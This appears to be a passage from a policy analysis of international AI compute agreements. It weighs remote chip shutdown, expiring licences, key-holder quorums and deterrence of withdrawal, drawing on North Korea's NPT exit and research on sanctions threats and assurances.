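The model can also be used to compare kinds of agreement, because the design that gives the first defector a smaller advantage should be more stable. On this basis, Aarne and Petrie tentatively favour verification-based agreements, in which chips prove compliance without blocking any work, over ruleset-based ones, in which chips block forbidden work.

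Either bloc can abandon a verification agreement overnight, so as soon as A detects B's cheating, it can put its own unrestricted chips to the same use, and B's chance of winning stays fairly close to 50%. Under a ruleset, B may have spent years secretly learning to defeat the controls, while A's chips stay restricted until A finds its own way around them. B could prolong its advantage by refusing to sign a new ruleset that would release A's chips. With Aarne and Petrie's illustrative values, defection is worth 0.74 if B has a 55% chance of winning under verification, and 1.08 if it has an 80% chance under a ruleset. The two percentages are invented, but they show how stronger controls on chips could make an agreement less stable.

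The size of B's advantage would depend on how it defeated the controls. If technicians had to open each tamper-proof enclosure by hand, B would free its chips slowly, but a software flaw could let it free much of its stock at once.

Verification has its own weakness, which Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang". Both blocs would keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, which they could use for forbidden work immediately if the agreement failed. The resulting race would be fast and dangerous. In the model, this danger makes the agreement more stable, because a higher risk of catastrophe makes defection less attractive. But it would also make any collapse worse.

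Aarne and Petrie allow for an exception, in which a bloc might be able to do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage by briefly breaking the rules at scale before anyone could respond. If governments thought this possible, verification alone would be unstable, and rules that blocked the attempt would be safer. But if verification worked almost in real time, the bloc would have to finish within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in April 2025.

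Their preference for verification assumes that violations are secret, and the comparison changes when a state withdraws openly. B's government cannot free its chips from a ruleset by announcing that it has left. Aarne and Petrie count this among the most important advantages of rulesets. They note that a state with its own chip industry could still leave by producing chips without the controls, but slowly enough for others to react. A lock is therefore a strong constraint on a government that leaves, unless that government has already learned to break it. Shared licences would make such a break more damaging, because B could defeat its own locks, leave, and then refuse to sign A's next licences, which would stop A's chips while B's kept running.

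### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in January 2003, when it expected sanctions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the withdrawal as a prominent test of treaty enforcement, and suggests revoking AI chip licences as a counterpart to the measures available against a nuclear violator.

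Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities. In return, the United States promised two reactors less suited to making weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of heating oil a year while they were being built (Kerr, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea over a suspected uranium enrichment programme. On 14 November, the American-led consortium that supplied the oil announced that it would suspend deliveries, beginning with the December shipment (Kerr 2002, *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*).

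North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart the frozen facilities. By 24 December it had cut the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had placed on the equipment, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. They left four days later. On 6 January the IAEA demanded that North Korea restore the safeguards, and its director said he would refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council if North Korea did not respond within weeks. On 10 January North Korea declared that it had left the NPT with immediate effect, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It had given notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal just before it took effect. In KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), the government claimed that it was only ending that suspension.

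North Korea's leaders clearly had sanctions in mind. In its statement, the government called the IAEA's deadline an "ultimatum" and gave it as one reason for leaving. The same day, its UN ambassador said that it would consider sanctions a declaration of war (United Nations, *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2003). The prospect of a penalty did not keep North Korea in the treaty and, by the government's own account, helped drive the country out.

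The North Korean case is weaker evidence against deterrence because the penalty was uncertain. An American spokesman had said in December that the United States would not necessarily apply sanctions, and South Korea's president argued against them. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, described a heated debate between the United States and Japan, South Korea, Russia and China over whether the Security Council should have any role. The Council imposed sanctions in 2006, but only after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. A compute licence that lapses unless renewed would not need such a vote, although the key holder would still have to decide not to sign the renewal.

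North Korea had also lost much of its reason to stay. Its oil deliveries had stopped before it left, and *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (Nautilus Institute, 2003) reports that its government said it might reverse the withdrawal if they resumed. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), adds that the United States had repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, even before North Korea began its secret enrichment. A penalty that a state is already suffering cannot deter it from leaving, and the same would be true of locked chips. In the extended model with winning worth 2, leaving is worth only 0.54 to a bloc whose chips are already locked. But if A locks B's chips over some other dispute, the agreement may soon be worth less than that to B.

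Sanctions and a shutdown also differ in what they take away. Sanctions would have hurt North Korea's economy, but the reactor and its spent fuel were on North Korean soil, and the CIA had estimated that the fuel held enough plutonium for several more weapons. Losing trade or oil did not stop the government from using them. A successful shutdown would disable the equipment a state needs for the forbidden work, so it could hinder that work as well as punish the state for leaving. In this respect, the North Korean case probably understates what a compute lock could do.

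The expulsion of the inspectors supports the opposite conclusion about some kinds of lock. Controls that depend on people at the site last only as long as the host government allows them, and North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors within ten days. *How to Catch a GPU* rates a complete shutdown as reliable inside the control regime, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, but B could end that access when it left the agreement. A licence check inside a hardened chip would still work after the inspectors left, but B's engineers could then attack the chip unobserved.

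North Korea is also an unusual country to draw lessons from because, as Finke notes, it is the only state to have used the NPT's exit clause. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that such cases obscure the successes of deterrence. Once US sanctions threats became credible in the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States tended not to start nuclear weapons programmes. Only insulated, inward-looking regimes went ahead, and sanctions then failed to stop them. Miller supports this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

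If Miller is right, the number of states that defy a penalty is weak evidence of how many it has deterred. However, deterring a state from starting a weapons programme differs somewhat from deterring it from leaving a treaty, and the states in Miller's account depended on the United States for security as well as trade. B, as a rival bloc, would not rely on A for protection. It might depend on A's side for chips, but B could try to make chips for itself, unlike military protection.

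## Whether the threat and the promise of restraint would both be believed

So far, B has assumed that A would refuse to sign its licences if B left the agreement and keep signing them if B stayed. B has little to fear from leaving if it doubts that A would refuse, and it cannot rely on staying to protect its chips if it doubts that A would keep signing. An assurance is a promise not to impose the threatened harm on a party that complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) quotes Schelling's example of a gunman whose warning, "One more step and I shoot", works only if the other man believes that stopping will save him.

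Governments tend to emphasize the threat more than the promise of restraint. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, found on average 13 times more threats than assurances in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987.

### Who has to act

To deter B from leaving, A threatens punishment before B has done anything. If B leaves anyway and A locks B's chips until it returns, A is trying to compel B. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) credits Schelling with drawing this distinction in 1960. Compelling is usually harder to combine with an assurance because, as Pauly explains, the punishment has often begun and the coercer must promise to stop it, whereas a state that deters may not have done anything yet.

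Whether A's inaction reassures B depends on how the switch works. If A has to send a command to stop B's chips, they keep running while A does nothing, but if the chips need licences that A must renew, they stop. Under a licence system, if B leaves the agreement and A's cabinet splits evenly over whether to punish it, B's chips will stop without a decision to stop them. Ministers who want to spare B, and any company or ally that lobbies for it, would have to persuade the cabinet to renew the licences. The "snapback" clause in Iran's 2015 nuclear deal shifted the burden in a similar way, since old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

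A lapsing licence makes the threat easier to carry out, but it doesn't commit A to carrying it out. A can still back down by renewing the licence, and B might withdraw from the agreement in the hope that it will.

The licence also affects whether B can trust A's promise of restraint. A has to renew it about four times a year to spare a compliant B, and could ask for something in return each time. But each renewal is also evidence of restraint. After five years, B would have seen A renew each chip's licence about 20 times, whereas if A held an unused stop command, B couldn't tell whether A had ever considered using it.

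Once A has locked B's chips, it can gain a concession only if B believes that A will unlock them in return. Ransomware hackers face the same problem. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which hackers encrypted the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid. Pauly attributes this to doubt that paying would restore the files. Some victims presumably had backups or didn't know how to pay, so doubt may explain less of the low payment rate than Pauly suggests. A could also do more than the hackers to prove its good faith, for instance by unlocking one data centre in advance.

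### What might make A hesitate

If hospitals in B use licensed chips to read scans or schedule treatment, a lock could harm patients, and A's voters and courts might object. B could retaliate by refusing A's licences, restricting trade or attacking A's networks. Companies in A would lose chip sales to B, and perhaps to other countries that feared the same treatment. Sanctions have done similar harm before. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) cites an estimate that sanctions cost the United States $18 billion a year in lost exports in the 1990s, and calls the damage they did to Iraq devastating.

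Allies may also disagree about the shutdown. A state that trades heavily with B might oppose it or rent B computing power while it lasts. In a dataset on sanctions since 1945, 51% of multilateral efforts succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. This suggests that a united group is more effective, although states may also find it easier to unite behind demands the target is likely to accept.

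Despite these drawbacks, A would gain something by carrying out its threat. In the extended model, if B leaves to race and its chips keep running, A has a 30% chance of winning, which is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.54. A lock that works half the time raises A's chance to 50% and the value to 0.90. A should therefore refuse B's licences unless the drawbacks lower its payoff by more than 0.36. Ordinary sanctions seldom weaken a competitor so directly. The threat is much less believable if B leaves in protest but stays within the agreement's limits, because A would then gain little from a lock and still face the drawbacks.

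B has to combine its doubts about A's resolve with its doubts about the technology. Suppose B thinks the lock is 80% reliable and A is 60% likely to refuse to sign. The shutdown then has a 48% chance of working, which is more than the 36% needed to deter B when winning is worth 2. If protests about hospitals reduce the chance of refusal to 40%, the shutdown's chance of working falls to 32% and B leaves.

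### What the record of sanctions threats can show

Nobody has tested a threat to shut down AI chips, so the closest statistical evidence comes from economic sanctions. The best-known dataset put the success rate of sanctions imposed between 1900 and 1990 at 34%, which one critic lowered to 5%. Drezner thought both figures were too low because researchers had mainly studied targets that refused to yield before sanctions were imposed. Only five of the dataset's 116 cases ended at the threat stage. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that expects to give in does better to give in before they begin.

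To find the missing cases, Drezner turned to American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, where threats were easier to observe. Many of these disputes ended before the United States imposed sanctions, and those that did produced significantly larger concessions than the rest. Drezner argues that security disputes are more similar to these than they look, since most of the demands in them are also modest. However, asking a rival bloc to give up its chance to win an AI race would be a large demand.

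Rivalry also makes concessions harder. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) models both sides as weighing future conflicts as well as immediate costs. If they expect to clash again, the target fears that conceding now will weaken it next time. Two blocs that distrust each other enough to want locks on their chips probably expect to clash again.

A larger dataset supports part of Drezner's argument. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases collected from news archives. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened to in the other 567. The success rate ranges from 27% to 56%, depending on whether negotiated settlements count as successes and whether cases with no known outcome count as failures.

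If settlements count as successes, 576 cases succeeded, 262 of them at the threat stage. The success rate was 46% in cases that ended with a threat and 37% in those where sanctions followed. Targets that held out until sanctions began were probably more stubborn, so the gap does not show that a threat works better than a sanction on the same target. Also, nearly half the cases were purely about trade.

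*Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, which accompanies a study using this dataset, reports that threats work much better when sanctions would cost the target more. This favours threatening a compute lock, because the lock could cost B a great deal.

The dataset's treatment of standing threats is a bigger problem for the comparison. American law, for example, threatens sanctions against any state that explodes a nuclear device, but Morgan and colleagues start a case only when a state breaks such a condition. They explain that otherwise every state that never considered a test would count as a success. A licence that lapses on withdrawal is also a standing threat. If ten states joined an AI agreement and one left, a dataset built on the same rules would record only the one that left. The sanctions record is therefore better evidence about changing a state's behaviour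 than about keeping it in an agreement.

### Why good behaviour might not protect B

Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded in only 18%, 29% or 31% of cases, depending on who did the counting. The selection problem that Drezner identified may affect these rates, but Pauly offers another explanation, the "assurance dilemma". Steps that make a coercer's threat more believable tend to make its promise of restraint less believable. A stronger coercer can punish the target more easily, whether or not the target complies.

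Pauly tests the idea on efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. These are four of at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to prevent nuclear proliferation. He uses archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to establish what the targets believed. Four cases can show how distrust affects a decision but not how often it decides the outcome.

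Unrelated disputes are one source of distrust. South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. An unrelated event can also undo a bargain soon after it is made. In August 2023, Iran agreed to release five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its frozen oil revenue. Iran released them, and the money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its use. Then Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had received any. A could refuse to sign licences over a border clash or an arrest, even if B had complied with every rule on AI.

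A change of government is another danger. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after Britain and the United States had worked for a long time to reassure Muammar Qaddafi. In 2011, their air forces helped to topple him. The United States also withdrew from the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Cebul and colleagues note that a reputation for restraint can belong to a leader as well as to a state, and that it fades with time. B might therefore not trust a new government in A that takes over the key.

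A state may also incriminate itself by complying. Pauly finds that Iraq in the 1990s admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew about its weapons programmes, because further admissions might have brought new demands. Saddam came to believe that his choice was between "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and stopped cooperating. If A requires detailed records before it renews a licence, B may worry that an honest report will give A a reason to refuse.

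But targets sometimes give way without much reassurance. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, under the threat created by the American invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly counts this as a partial concession because Iran moved some of the work into forms that were easier to deny. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* presents a model in which threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them.

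B could lose the use of its chips even if A kept every promise. Suppose each renewal has a 1% chance of failing because of a software fault or a broken connection. With 90-day licences, the chance of at least one lockout in ten years is about 33%. With weekly licences, it is about 41% in a single year. Shorter licences would cut off a departing state sooner but make accidents more likely. If owners could renew a month before expiry, engineers would have time to fix most failures.

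Hackers would find some attacks on licences easier than attacks on a stop command. They would have to forge a command, but they could lock chips that need licences just by blocking the renewals for long enough. B might not be able to tell such an attack from A deliberately refusing to renew.

### When fear of abuse outweighs the threat

All these risks reduce the value of staying. To illustrate with invented numbers, if winning is worth 2 and a shutdown works half the time, leaving is worth 0.90 and staying is worth 1. Suppose B sees a 15% chance that A will lock B's chips even though B has complied, and that B would then lose 0.8, most of the agreement's value. Staying is then worth 1 − 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.88, so B leaves. B would be indifferent at a 12.5% chance of abuse. A 2% chance each year adds up to about 15% over eight years, so B could reach that estimate without thinking A especially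 treacherous.

In this example, the lock still makes leaving less attractive, reducing B's gain from 0.26 to 0.02 even with a 15% chance of abuse. Fear of abuse weakens the deterrent enough to change B's decision from staying to leaving, but B would also have left if there were no lock.

A lock can also drive out a state that would otherwise have stayed. A compliant B leaves its locks intact, so A can abuse them at any time, but a departing B can attack them. The lock may therefore work better against a state that complies than against one that leaves. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the shutdown has only a 10% chance of working after B leaves:

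| Situation | Staying | Leaving | Better for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning worth 2, no lock | 1.00 | 1.26 | Leave |
| Winning worth 2, 50% lock, no fear of abuse | 1.00 | 0.90 | Stay |
| Winning worth 2, 50% lock, 15% chance of abuse | 0.88 | 0.90 | Leave |
| Winning worth 1.5, no lock | 1.00 | 0.95 | Stay |
| Winning worth 1.5, 10% lock, 15% chance of abuse | 0.88 | 0.89 | Leave |

In the last case, A would have done better to install no lock. B will tolerate a higher chance of abuse if the lock is more reliable. If winning is worth 2 and the shutdown works 75% of the time, leaving is worth 0.72, and B stays unless the chance of abuse exceeds 35%.

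An experiment by Cebul and colleagues suggests that people weigh threats and assurances together. In March 2018, they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands, and threatened to pressure American forces in the region if the United States refused. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more concessions.

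Respondents who read that China had kept its deal were about 13% less willing to resist its demand. Their trust in its assurance was about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale, and they were no less likely to believe its threat. Military superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable. The increase in the threat's believability was about twice as large as the decrease in the assurance's, so greater power still made people more willing to give in.

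This supports the idea that a powerful lock could deter despite the distrust it causes. But the typical respondent was unsure at first whether China would carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat more believable. Cebul and colleagues warn that if people already believe a threat, more power may do little except weaken the assurance. If B is already sure that A would lock its chips, a faster or harsher lock could make B more likely to leave.

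The experiment tested members of the public, who had no data centres or careers at stake, and a cabinet might weigh the same considerations quite differently. The effects were also small. What people read about China's past conduct explained only about 2% of the variation in how much they trusted its assurance.

### Rules, audits and mutual exposure

Defenders of remote shutdown can reply that a well-designed agreement would make abuse less likely. It could list the only grounds for refusing a licence and exclude other disputes. Pauly describes a similar separation in the 2015 talks with Iran, in which the American government kept sanctions over the nuclear programme apart from those over missiles and foreign policy. Such a rule would make abuse easier to recognise, though A could still ignore it.

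If hospital systems belong to the baseline ruleset, they keep running after a licence expires. B then has less to fear from an abusive or accidental shutdown, and A has less reason to hesitate to shut down B's compute if B really withdraws. This is an exception to the assurance dilemma because it makes both the threat and the assurance more credible, though B would also lose less by leaving.

Audits could reduce the fear of secret flaws in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, rising to 95% for 3,000 compromised devices. But testers must also recognise the flaw, which is harder if it is part of the approved design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency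 deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the components together and justify each choice to one another.

If the blocs can't collaborate, each could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly make a device accept forbidden work. However, a fault in either processor would also lock the device, which could make accidental lockouts more likely. Auditing the hardware also can't establish whether A's next government will sign.

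Mutual exposure also gives A a reason to keep signing. If this reduced the chance of abuse from 15% to 5%, staying would be worth 0.96 to B, more than the 0.90 it would get by leaving. But the same exposure weakens A's threat, because B could leave and offer to keep signing A's licences as long as A kept signing B's. If A feared for its own data centres, it might agree. If this possibility reduced the chance of a successful shutdown from 50% to 32%, leaving would be worth 1.03 to B, more than the 0.96 from staying. A could not make that bargain if the chips also required the signature of someone B could not threaten.

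## Who holds the key

B can bargain with A for its licences only if A alone decides whether to grant them. If B's chips also need a third party's signature, or could run on that signature instead of A's, B has to deal with the third party as well. The number of key holders and the number who must sign therefore determine how strong the shutdown threat is and how well a compliant state is protected from it.

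If a chip needs signatures from k of n key holders, it stops once n − k + 1 of them refuse. With five holders and three required signatures, it takes three refusals to stop the chip. Raising k makes a shutdown easier. Petrie and Aarne sketch a short program that would apply such a rule inside the guarantee processor. It counts valid signatures, ignores duplicates and unknown signers, and accepts the file once the count reaches k.

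If a chip license needs signatures from any k of n key holders, each with its own signing facility, a thief who steals k keys can license chips that the holders want to stop. A saboteur who disables n − k + 1 facilities can stop chips that the holders want to keep running. If there is only one key, a single successful attack is enough for either purpose. If three holders must all sign, a thief needs all three keys, but a saboteur needs to disable only one facility. If any one of the three may sign, a thief needs only one key, but a saboteur must disable all three facilities.

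### Five possible key holders

Many proposals for AI agreements include some kind of switch. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* surveys, six include kill switches or licences that a chip can check offline. The survey covers only technical feasibility, though, and leaves aside institutions and disputes over sovereignty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that schemes for sharing the power to disable chips exist as concepts but not as detailed designs. The main options differ as follows:

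| Key holder | Who can stop whose chips | Who can block a shutdown | If the holder cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier state alone | The supplier can stop every customer's | No customer | All customers' chips stop |
| Home government | Each government can stop those on its own territory | The home government | That country's chips stop |
| Rival blocs with each other's keys | Each bloc can stop the other's | Neither bloc | The other bloc's chips stop |
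| Quorum of states | Enough states refusing together can stop anyone's | Any group that can supply the required signatures | Chips stop if too few states sign |
| International secretariat | The secretariat can stop any member's | No member, unless the treaty lets members overrule it | Depends on whether renewal needs a vote |

A supplier state that holds the only key can keep licensing its own chips while shutting down everyone else's. Congressman Foster's planned licensing bill could create a similar arrangement if it covered exports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that many states will find this single point of geopolitical leverage unacceptable, and that this is a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a warning that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off switch. A change of government in the supplier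 state would also affect every customer at once.

Under the second arrangement, each chip needs a licence from the government of the country where it operates. Aarne and Petrie see this as a remedy for what they call the "missing chips problem", in which a government hides chips in a secret data centre and claims to have lost them. If the government could prove that it had issued no licences for those chips, other states would know that the chips could not run. However, Petrie and colleagues consider it harder to prove that a government has not signed something than that it has. Proving that it has not would probably require evidence from every device that stores a copy of the key.

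Home licensing is useful against smugglers, but it cannot deter withdrawal, because a government that leaves the agreement will keep signing its own licences. If home licensing fails, the damage mostly stays within one country. A junta that seized the capital could cut off its opponents' data centres but not those in other countries. A thief who copied the key could license smuggled chips in the country it came from.

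If rival blocs A and B hold each other's keys, B's chips depend on A's licensing office. A budget dispute or a fire in A could stop B's chips, and B might mistake the stoppage for an attack. B would also have a strong motive to steal the key A holds, since B could then license its own chips and leave the agreement without risking a shutdown. If a faction that wanted to break the agreement took over A's government, it would gain control of B's chips, but B could still respond by refusing to license A's chips. Chips in neutral countries need a separate rule, and if that rule requires both blocs to sign each licence, either bloc can stop those chips.

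Gomes proposes requiring a quorum, so that no single government, chip company or regulator could throttle chips remotely, revoke their licences or restrict where they work. Independent auditors would have access to tamper-evident records of every enforcement action, and the powers would lapse unless the parties periodically renewed them. Civil society groups could challenge decisions before a review body. Gomes compares the arrangement to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open.

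Gomes's rule sets how many states must agree to stop a chip, whereas a licence scheme sets how many must agree to keep it running. If a shutdown requires four of five states to agree, any two signatures must be enough for a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that requiring approval from "all or a majority" of governments could reduce any single party's control over the kill switch. Majority approval does this, but if every government must approve, any one of them can stop the chips by withholding approval. The same paper rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. It lists three open questions: who manages the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what happens when a signatory does not respond.

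An international secretariat could hold one key on behalf of all the parties. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that every major power would trust with that authority, and they propose the guarantee processor partly as a substitute for such a body. The usual model is the IAEA, but it works with its members' consent and cannot disable a nuclear plant remotely. Gomes wants an AI agency with similar functions. It could suspend a violator's certification and refer serious cases to an enforcement body, but it would depend on states to impose export controls.

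If a secretariat holds the signing key, a state might capture it by hosting it, paying for it or filling its senior posts, and a hacker would have only one signing facility to attack. If the governing council must vote to renew licences, a deadlock stops every member's chips. If staff renew licences automatically unless the council votes to refuse, a deadlock protects the state accused of a violation.

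### Three blocs and three keys

In a simple example of a quorum, three blocs, A, B and C, each hold one key. Every chip needs its own licence, and B is considering leaving the agreement.

If any one signature is enough, B can sign its own licences and nobody else can shut it down. Aarne and Petrie suggest this rule as a protection against abuse, because disabling a device then takes consensus among the key-holding states. It does protect a country without a key, whose chips stop only if A, B and C all refuse to sign. But it also exempts the key holders from shutdown, and their departure would matter most.

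If a chip needs signatures from two of the three blocs, B can sign for its own chips but needs a second signature from A or C, so A and C can stop B's chips only by acting together. If all three must sign, any one bloc can stop another's chips, or everyone's, by itself.

We can compare these rules using the extended model from earlier, with winning worth 2 and invented probabilities. Suppose A and C decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of refusing to sign for B while B complies and an 80% chance if B leaves. The locks always work while B complies, but only 80% of the time after B leaves and its engineers attack them. B loses 0.8 if its chips lock while it is complying.

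| Signatures needed | Chance that a compliant B is locked out | Chance of a working shutdown after B leaves | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Two | 1% | 51% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Three | 19% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

B leaves under the first rule and stays under the other two. The three-signature rule deters B slightly more strongly, since staying beats leaving by 0.14 instead of 0.10. But it does so by making both options worse for B, so B would have less reason to join. The three-signature rule is also more sensitive to distrust. If A and C each had a 20% chance of refusing a compliant B, staying would still be worth 0.97 under the two-signature rule, but 0.71 under the three-signature rule, the same as leaving.

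The advantage of two signatures depends on C's independence. If C always voted with A, B would in effect face A alone, with a 10% chance of a groundless lockout. If C had secretly promised to keep signing for B, there would be no shutdown, and leaving would again be worth 1.26. B therefore has good reason to seek C's support before withdrawing, perhaps by offering trade or military protection, and A has good reason to offer C more.

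### Approvers and updates that expire

In an appendix to their 2025 report, Aarne and Petrie describe a multilateral arrangement for a ruleset-based agreement. They consider its basic form simple and likely to work:

1. **Approval.** A new version of the firmware and its rules needs signatures from all of the *approvers*, who would probably be major states or blocs. The guarantee processor receives their public keys during assembly.
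2. **Expiry.** Each version has a limited lifetime, for example three months. If the owner has not installed a newer version by then, the chip locks or falls back to a baseline ruleset.
3. **Extension.** Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can prolong the life of the current version.

Requiring unanimous approval makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends, but it is slow and lets the approver least worried about AI block any new restriction. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a reason to join.

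Aarne and Petrie also consider a vote in which k of n votes would pass a new rule. They say a state needs n − k votes to block a rule, but it needs n − k + 1. If passing a rule takes seven votes out of ten, a state with three votes cannot block it, because the other seven are enough. A coalition could then throttle a type of chip that mainly one state uses, or pressure a leading state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

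Expiry keeps owners on the latest rules, but an approver could exploit the deadline by demanding concessions for its signature. If the approvers cannot agree on the next version and nobody can extend the current one, every chip in the scheme locks at expiry. Extensions are meant to prevent this, but the parties must also decide how many signatures an extension requires.

If one approver can extend a version alone, it can cheat. Suppose new evidence of danger leads all three blocs to sign stricter rules. B could secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. If an extension needs two signatures out of three, B cannot do this alone, but two blocs can collude to make demands of the third by threatening to let the version expire. If all three share that version, carrying out the threat would stop the two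 blocs' own chips too. With individual licences, they could keep their own chips running and stop only the third bloc's.

Aarne and Petrie suggest other ways to prevent secret extensions. Chips could prove which version they were running and block any return to an older one, although a state might claim that it had lost some chips in transit. Each approver's signing key could also be kept inside a guarantee processor that numbered everything it signed and would not approve two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this second idea to further research.

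### A state that frees its own chips

An approver's refusal is most dangerous if the approver has already broken its own locks and so no longer needs anyone else's signature. Aarne and Petrie give this danger as a reason to allow extensions.

Suppose A, B and C have 100 units of computing power each. B secretly frees 30 of its units and then refuses to sign the next version of the rules. Unless the current version is extended, the other 270 units lock when it expires. B's 30 units are then the only ones in the scheme that still work. B loses the use of its other 70 units, but it might accept that loss in return for a monopoly.

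If two signatures are enough to extend the current version, A and C can avoid a shutdown without B's signature. Their 200 units and B's 70 controlled units keep running under the old rules. B still has an advantage, because its 30 free units are the only ones that can do forbidden work, but A and C have time to respond.

This defence does not work in an agreement between only two blocs, because a majority would require both. B could refuse to sign either the extension or the new version, and all of A's chips would lock. If one signature were enough for an extension, A could keep its chips running, but B could do the same after leaving and would have no shutdown to fear. A third approver that decides independently protects the parties against a withheld signature and still lets them shut down the chips of a state that leaves.

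### What could keep running after expiry

A key holder who withheld a signature would do less harm under a baseline ruleset. Aarne and Petrie compare such a ruleset to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee certain kinds of computation whatever the key holders decide. If it allowed most uses other than research and development, the parties might not need extensions, and states might accept a vote without a veto. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

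They also expect a baseline ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware. To allow small clusters, the guarantee processor has to confirm that its cluster is small and that the cluster's outside connections are too slow for it to join a larger one. The second test is becoming less useful as developers learn to train models over slow connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

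Approving particular models for the baseline is also risky, because the approval would be irrevocable and people might discover how to misuse a model long after its release. The choice of signatory matters too, since a state that could approve its own workloads could undermine the common rules. Petrie and Aarne add that the right minimum is hard to choose. A generous one limits what the agreement can enforce, but a very strict one is almost the same as having none. Either would be hard to correct later.

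A "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive, might be easier to build. Versions would not expire, and owners would install only updates that gave them more freedom. This would prevent any party from extracting concessions by refusing to sign, but it would also rule out using expiry to stop a departing state's chips.

### The case for a mutual veto

The parties could agree that each of them should be able to stop everyone, rather than trying to prevent any one approver from doing so. Aarne and Petrie note that AI development could then go ahead only with the consent of all the major blocs, which some might consider justified for a technology that could threaten humanity's survival. The simplest form would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing power through operating licences. A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments,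 but it would be harder to build.

Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly. They intend it to give a lagging state leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Without that leverage, a state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI might feel pressure to use its forces before the leader's AI made them obsolete. Aarne and Petrie liken the veto to a less volatile version of a standoff in which rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

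This kind of veto conflicts with using a shutdown to deter withdrawal. Deterrence requires A to keep signing as long as B complies, but under a mutual veto A may refuse simply because B is ahead. In the earlier example, with a shutdown that works half the time, leaving is worth 0.90 to B. If B sees a 20% chance of a lasting veto that would lower its payoff by 0.8, staying is worth only 0.84, so B leaves. A veto that covered only new training runs would be much easier to combine with deterrence. If it lowered B's payoff by 0.3, staying would be worth 0.94, and B would stay.

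Leading states may object to both kinds. Aarne and Petrie call such guarantees "a big ask" and think leading states would much prefer to promise to limit how they use AI, for example by not developing technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Lagging states have reason to refuse this offer, because checking the promise could eventually mean monitoring a country's entire research system. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, lagging states might also have lost the economic and military strength to bargain over it.

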